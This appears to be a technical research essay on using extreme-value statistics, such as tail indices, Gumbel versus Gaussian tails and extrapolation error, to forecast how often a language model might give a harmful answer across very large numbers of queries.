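Google's Gemma 2 models limit output logits directly. They replace each output logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30), which barely changes small logits and keeps every logit between −30 and 30. A raw logit of 10 becomes 9.6, and one of 60 becomes 28.9. Chen and colleagues measured an internal activation of 157,696 in Gemma 2 27B, so a model can have very large internal activations even when its output logits are capped.

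Capping also changes the tail's shape. If the raw logits had an exponential tail with scale σ, the capped logits would have a Weibull-type tail with ξ = −σ/15. But capping preserves the order of the tokens, so it doesn't change the probability that a given token has the highest logit. Wu and Hilton's rare-token problem would therefore have the same answer with or without the cap, even though the tail indices would differ.

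### Direct measurements of output logits

The closest direct measurement comes from Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*. They took ten models with up to 3 billion parameters, ran them on ten books and sorted the output logits at each position from highest to lowest. The r-th highest logit was close to

μ − α log r,

with α between 1.41 and 1.70 on average, depending on the model. This means that the number of tokens with a logit above x falls roughly as e^(−x/α), an exponential tail. On the scale of e^z, which is proportional to the token's probability, the same curve is a power law with ξ = α.

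However, this tail describes logits across the vocabulary at one position, while forecasting requires the tail of one token's logit, or of the maximum logit, across many inputs. The rate at which logits fall from the top token to the 2,000th on one input does not show how often the top token's logit is extreme across inputs.

Even as a description of logits across the vocabulary, the fit does not distinguish an exponential tail from a Gaussian one. The straight line explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and did equally well on simulated Gaussian values. Narashiman and colleagues emphasise that the slope, α, is steeper for trained models than for simulated Gaussians, where it was about 0.3. But the slope depends on how widely the values spread, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 would have a slope of about 1.5, inside the range they found.

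They also fitted a curve with one more parameter, a · r^(−b) + c, which reduced the typical error from 0.130 to 0.087 for Llama 3.2 1B. This curve has the same form as the quantiles of a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = b, so the fitted b would estimate the tail index across the vocabulary, but they do not give its value when comparing the curves.

No study appears to report a tail index (ξ) for the maximum output logit across inputs. Narashiman and colleagues' data would allow a first estimate, because they stored the 2,000 highest logits at about 20,000 positions in each book. That gives around 200,000 maxima per model, of which 2,000 are in the top 1%. If those 2,000 were independent, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.02 when ξ is near zero. The real error would be larger because neighbouring positions share almost all of their text.

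Two models with identical probabilities can also have different tails for the maximum logit, because adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap between the two highest logits avoids this problem, and the stored data include it. For a particular harmful output, the margin between its token's logit and the highest alternative would be more useful still, measured on realistic prompts as well as books.

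## Do accurate forecasts reveal the tail type?

Without a measured tail index for output logits, the main argument for a Gumbel-type tail is still that forecasts assuming one are fairly accurate. This is weak evidence, because tails of the other two types could have led to similarly accurate forecasts over the distances tested so far.

### Two methods, one domain of attraction

Jones and colleagues compare a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores with a log-normal baseline fitted to the whole distribution. Both are of Gumbel type, so the comparison is between ways of fitting rather than between tail types.

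A line through the ten highest scores would probably follow the true tail better than a bell curve fitted to typical queries, even if that tail were bounded or a power law. The Gumbel-tail method should therefore forecast better than the baseline under all three tail types, so its better forecasts aren't evidence for any one of them. The baseline's frequent underestimates show that the scores are not simply Gaussian, but many distributions of each tail type would produce the same errors.

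The straight-line fit also fixes ξ at zero instead of estimating it. Its two fitted parameters set only the level and scale of the tail. Good forecasts would support ξ = 0 only if fits with other values of ξ would have forecast badly.

The earlier worked example allows a check. Its test of 1,000 queries had log p = −20 at the top 1% and −16 at the top 0.1%. Call the rise in the elicitation score between those two points d. In a generalized Pareto tail, each further tenfold increase in rarity adds 10^ξ times the previous rise, so the rise from the top 1% to the one-in-100,000 query is

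d · (1 + 10^ξ + 100^ξ).

When ξ = 0, this equals 3d, the straight line. The table gives the elicitation probabilities for five values of ξ, all of which match the test exactly at both points.

| ξ of the elicitation score | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
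| 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.998 |

With 1,000 test queries, the published forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 16 to 30 on average. At one in 100,000, about the limit of those experiments, changing ξ from 0 to −0.1 or 0.1 changes the predicted risk by a factor of only 4 to 6, which errors of that size would hide. In the last column, the same change in ξ determines whether the worst query is nearly harmless or succeeds more than half the time.

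### What ten points can say about ξ

If the method estimated ξ from its ten scores, the standard-error formula from the toxicity study would give 1/√10, or about 0.32, for ξ near zero. The 95% range would then be roughly plus or minus 0.6, though this is only an indication because the formula holds for large samples. In the worked example, values of ξ from −0.6 to 0.6 would put the elicitation probability of the one-in-100,000 query anywhere from about 3 in ten million to more than 80%.

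The formula probably makes estimates from such small samples look more accurate than they are. Belzile and Davison simulated generalized Pareto data with 20 to 50 exceedances and found that estimates of ξ tended to be too low, more so in the smaller samples. Overestimates of the scale partly offset this, but long extrapolations still tended to underestimate the extremes.

Setting ξ to zero is therefore sensible for a forecaster with ten data points. This adds some bias but greatly reduces random error, so a fixed value that is slightly wrong can easily give better forecasts than a value estimated from the data. That explains the method's accuracy even if the true ξ is not zero.

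A forecast can be more accurate when it assumes the wrong tail type. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* compares an exponential-tail estimator with the Weissman estimator, which assumes a power law, and shows that the power law can give smaller errors for some Gumbel-type distributions. For example, if the logarithm of a lognormal variable has a standard deviation of 2, an exponential tail drawn through the 1% and 0.1% points puts the one-in-100,000 value at about a quarter of its true value, while a power law drawn through the same points puts it at about twice its true value. Someone who chose the tail type by forecast accuracy would pick Fréchet, although the lognormal is Gumbel-type.

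### A Gaussian tail looks bounded

Direct estimates of ξ run into a related problem. The local shape is the derivative of S/f, and for a standard Gaussian the density satisfies f′ = −xf, which gives

local shape at x = x · S/f − 1.

This reproduces the earlier values of −0.20 at the top 5% and −0.13 at the top 1%. Further out, it gives −0.08 at the top 0.1%, −0.05 at one in 100,000 and −0.04 at one in a million. These values are the same for any mean and standard deviation.

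According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model*, R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett noticed in 1928 that, at finite levels, a bounded tail approximates Gaussian maxima better than the Gumbel limit does. The error from using the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of queries. Going from a thousand queries to a billion triples log n, which cuts the error to about a third. If the local shape replaces the Gumbel limit's shape of zero, the error shrinks as 1/(log n)², so the same increase cuts it to about a ninth.

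A slightly negative estimate of ξ is about as consistent with a Gaussian as with a truly bounded tail, because fitting the top 1% of a very large Gaussian sample gives a ξ of about −0.09. All four of Zhou's intervals for toxicity log-odds contain that value, though Mistral-Nemo's only just does. Three of the four also contain −0.05, and two contain zero. On this evidence, the log-odds could be Gaussian, bounded or, for some of the models, exponential.

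### A straight line through a curved tail

If elicitation scores had a Gaussian tail, the Gumbel-tail method would assume the right limiting type but still be biased. For example, if the scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the score is −2.30 at the top 1% and −2.07 at the top 0.1%. A line through those two quantiles rises by 0.23 for every tenfold increase in queries. The true score rises by less with each further tenfold increase, so the line overestimates it.

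| Rarity of the query | Forecast p | True p | Forecast divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 | 1.3 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0037 | 1.8 |
| One in a million | 0.018 | 0.0080 | 2.3 |
| One in a billion | 0.13 | 0.036 | 3.7 |

A smaller test makes the bias worse. With 100 queries, the ten highest scores run from about the top 10% to the top 1%. A line through those two quantiles gives 0.020 for the one-in-100,000 query, more than five times the true value.

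The published errors look somewhat like those expected from a Gaussian tail. When Jones and colleagues forecast which search for harmful queries would do better, their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. On single multiple-choice questions with 100 test queries, the share of forecasts that were too low fell from 27% for deployments of 10,000 queries to 17% for deployments of 90,000. For deployments of 10,000, that share rose from 27% to 35% as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000. A Gaussian tail would produce both trends.

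The match is only suggestive. Even in an exponential tail, noise causes an upward bias that also grows with distance. For sets of ten questions, the share of underestimates shows no clear trend with deployment size. The bias in the table is also small compared with the reported errors. At one in 100,000 it is a factor of 1.8, while the average error was a factor of 16 or more.

More test data would not remove the bias if deployments grew as well. de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, studies forecasts from the one-in-t level to the one-in-t^λ level as t grows, with λ fixed. For a normal distribution, the relative error of an exponential tail does not go to zero. Its size is easy to work out. For large t, the score at the one-in-t level is about √(2 log t) standard deviations, and the scale of the tail there is about 1/√(2 log t). An exponential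 tail that starts at this level therefore overstates the remaining rise in score by a factor that tends to

(1 + √λ)/2.

The excess is 21% when going from a thousand queries to a million (λ = 2) and 37% when going from a thousand to a billion (λ = 3).

How far one can extrapolate depends on more than the tail's domain of attraction. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, derive the safe extrapolation distance from a further condition on how quickly a tail approaches its limit. *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* likewise finds that, within the Gumbel domain, some distributions allow much less extrapolation than others. Belonging to a domain is also a weak property, since most well-known distributions belong to one (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026).

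### Queries the test never drew

Suppose the tail is not one smooth curve because one query in 50,000 belongs to a separate, far riskier group, such as queries in a format that safety training missed. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these riskier queries, in which case the tail fitted to it describes only the ordinary ones.

If ordinary queries follow the Gaussian example and every query in the risky group has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer, the one-in-100,000 query has p = 0.5, but the line gives 0.0066. A perfect estimate of ξ for the ordinary queries would not help. A deployment of 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of containing at least one risky query.

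The published experiments could reveal a group of this size, because each pool of 100,000 queries would contain about two queries from it. They would usually miss a group that makes up one query in ten million, even though a deployment of a billion queries would include about a hundred from that group.

A fit that seems reasonable can badly underestimate the chance of an extreme event, as rainfall in Venezuela shows. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell on the coast in three days, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison report that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 had implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years. The wettest day brought more than 410 mm, almost three times the previous record. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) reanalysed the data using all the available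 records, accounted more fully for uncertainty and allowed for changing conditions, and found the event much more plausible. They warn that naive use of extreme value methods can create a false sense of security.

### Similar queries and users who adapt

The formulas for worst-query risk treat queries as independent draws. But real traffic contains many near-copies, because users reword and retry failed requests and share successful jailbreaks.

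In an extreme case, queries might arrive in groups of 25 identical copies, so a deployment of 100,000 would contain only 4,000 distinct queries. In the Gaussian example, the score that one query in 4,000 exceeds corresponds to p = 0.0009, so a forecast that assumes 100,000 independent queries would be more than four times too high even with the correct tail. If the test queries also came in groups of 25, the ten highest scores would all come from copies of one query. They would be identical, so no line could be fitted to them.

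Rewording a question can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, as the paraphrase data from Angell and colleagues show. Ten high scores might therefore come from rewordings of only two or three questions. The slope of the line would then mostly reflect how much wording matters for those questions, not how risk varies across questions.

Users who adapt are a harder problem. When someone keeps the wordings that nearly worked and varies them, their queries no longer come from the population the developer tested, and each round moves them towards riskier queries. A tail fitted to the old population does not bound the tail of the new one. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or small beta tests, which helps with ordinary users but does not anticipate later changes. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating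 the forecast. This shortens each extrapolation and lets a developer notice a shift, though possibly only after the first dangerous queries have arrived.

### How useful is a forecast with the wrong tail?

A defender of the Gumbel-tail method can fairly argue that developers need a usable estimate rather than a theorem about limits. Over two or three orders of magnitude, a straight line can be accurate enough for many purposes, even if the tail eventually departs from it.

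Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, examined 169 rainfall records from Europe and the United States, each at least 100 years long. With the two more reliable fitting methods, the estimate of ξ was positive at more than 90% of the stations, and he settled on a value of 0.15, which means a Fréchet-type tail. Engineers had used the Gumbel distribution for decades, and his simulations suggest one reason is that such a tail looks Gumbel-type in records of 20 to 50 years.

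The Gumbel and Fréchet-type distributions gave much the same rainfall for return periods below 50 years, so either was adequate for city drains, which engineers usually design for the worst storm in 5 to 10 years. But a dam has to withstand the 10,000-year flood to keep the risk of overtopping to 1% over 100 years. At Athens, which has a 143-year record, the Gumbel fit gave half as much rain at the 20,000-year level as the Fréchet-type fit.

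Tail shape affects a forecast from a test of 1,000 queries much less when the forecast is for 100,000 queries than when it is for a billion. In the first table in this section, the forecasts for ξ = −0.1 and ξ = 0.1 differ by a factor of about 24 at one in 100,000 and by a factor of more than 2,000 at one in a billion.

Extrapolations look shorter when measured in log n, as de Valk does. The longest published extrapolation, from 100 queries to 90,000, multiplies log n by 2.5, and going from 1,000 to a billion multiplies it by 3. That gives some support to the claim by Jones and colleagues that billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation. But de Valk's argument is for a more flexible curve than the Gumbel-tail method uses. In the simplest form of de Valk's curve, the score rises as a power θ of log n, with θ = 1 for an exponential tail and θ = 1/2 for a Gaussian. The Gumbel-tail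 method fixes θ at 1.

The defence also fails when a decision depends on the limit. A developer might want to know whether any query could succeed more than one time in ten. They can't learn that from a forecast for 100,000 queries. Proof that the scores are Gumbel-type wouldn't settle it either, because a Gumbel-type tail can still have a finite upper end. Short-range accuracy also doesn't help if the test leaves out a risky group or users change their behaviour.

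### A test that could tell tails apart

The pools of 100,000 queries per topic are large enough for a much sharper test than the published one. A researcher could fit several curves to half of each pool and check them against the other half, keeping all rewordings of a question in the same half. The curves should include an exponential tail, a Gaussian tail, de Valk's curve and a generalized Pareto tail with ξ free, each fitted to log p, log-odds and ψ. The researcher would set the threshold in advance, to avoid choosing one afterwards that makes the results look better, and repeat the fits at neighbouring thresholds, as Zhou recommends.

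The top 1% of 50,000 queries contains 500 scores, which reduces the standard error of ξ from about 0.32 to 0.045. The held-out half can then test predictions of far quantiles. If a fit places the one-in-10,000 level correctly, about five held-out queries per topic should exceed it, or 95 over the 19 topics. If the scores were Gaussian, as in the earlier example, the straight line would place that level too high, and only about 55 would exceed it. Ignoring error in the fitted line, that shortfall is about four standard deviations. In a single topic, the difference between three exceedances and the expected five would be too small to distinguish from chance.

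Counting exceedances also makes the comparison fair across scales, because queries rank in the same order on every scale. The exercise is worth repeating with tests of 1,000 queries, where a fixed ξ might forecast better even if the large samples showed that its value was wrong.

This would establish which curve works best out to about one query in 10,000. Distinguishing a Gaussian from a tail with a finite upper limit is much harder, because the only sign of the difference is that the Gaussian's local shape moves slowly towards zero, by 0.05 between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Detecting a change that small 80% of the time would take about 2,500 scores above the top-0.1% threshold, and so about 2.5 million queries per topic. Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes a single pass through the model per query, so a large developer could probably run that many.
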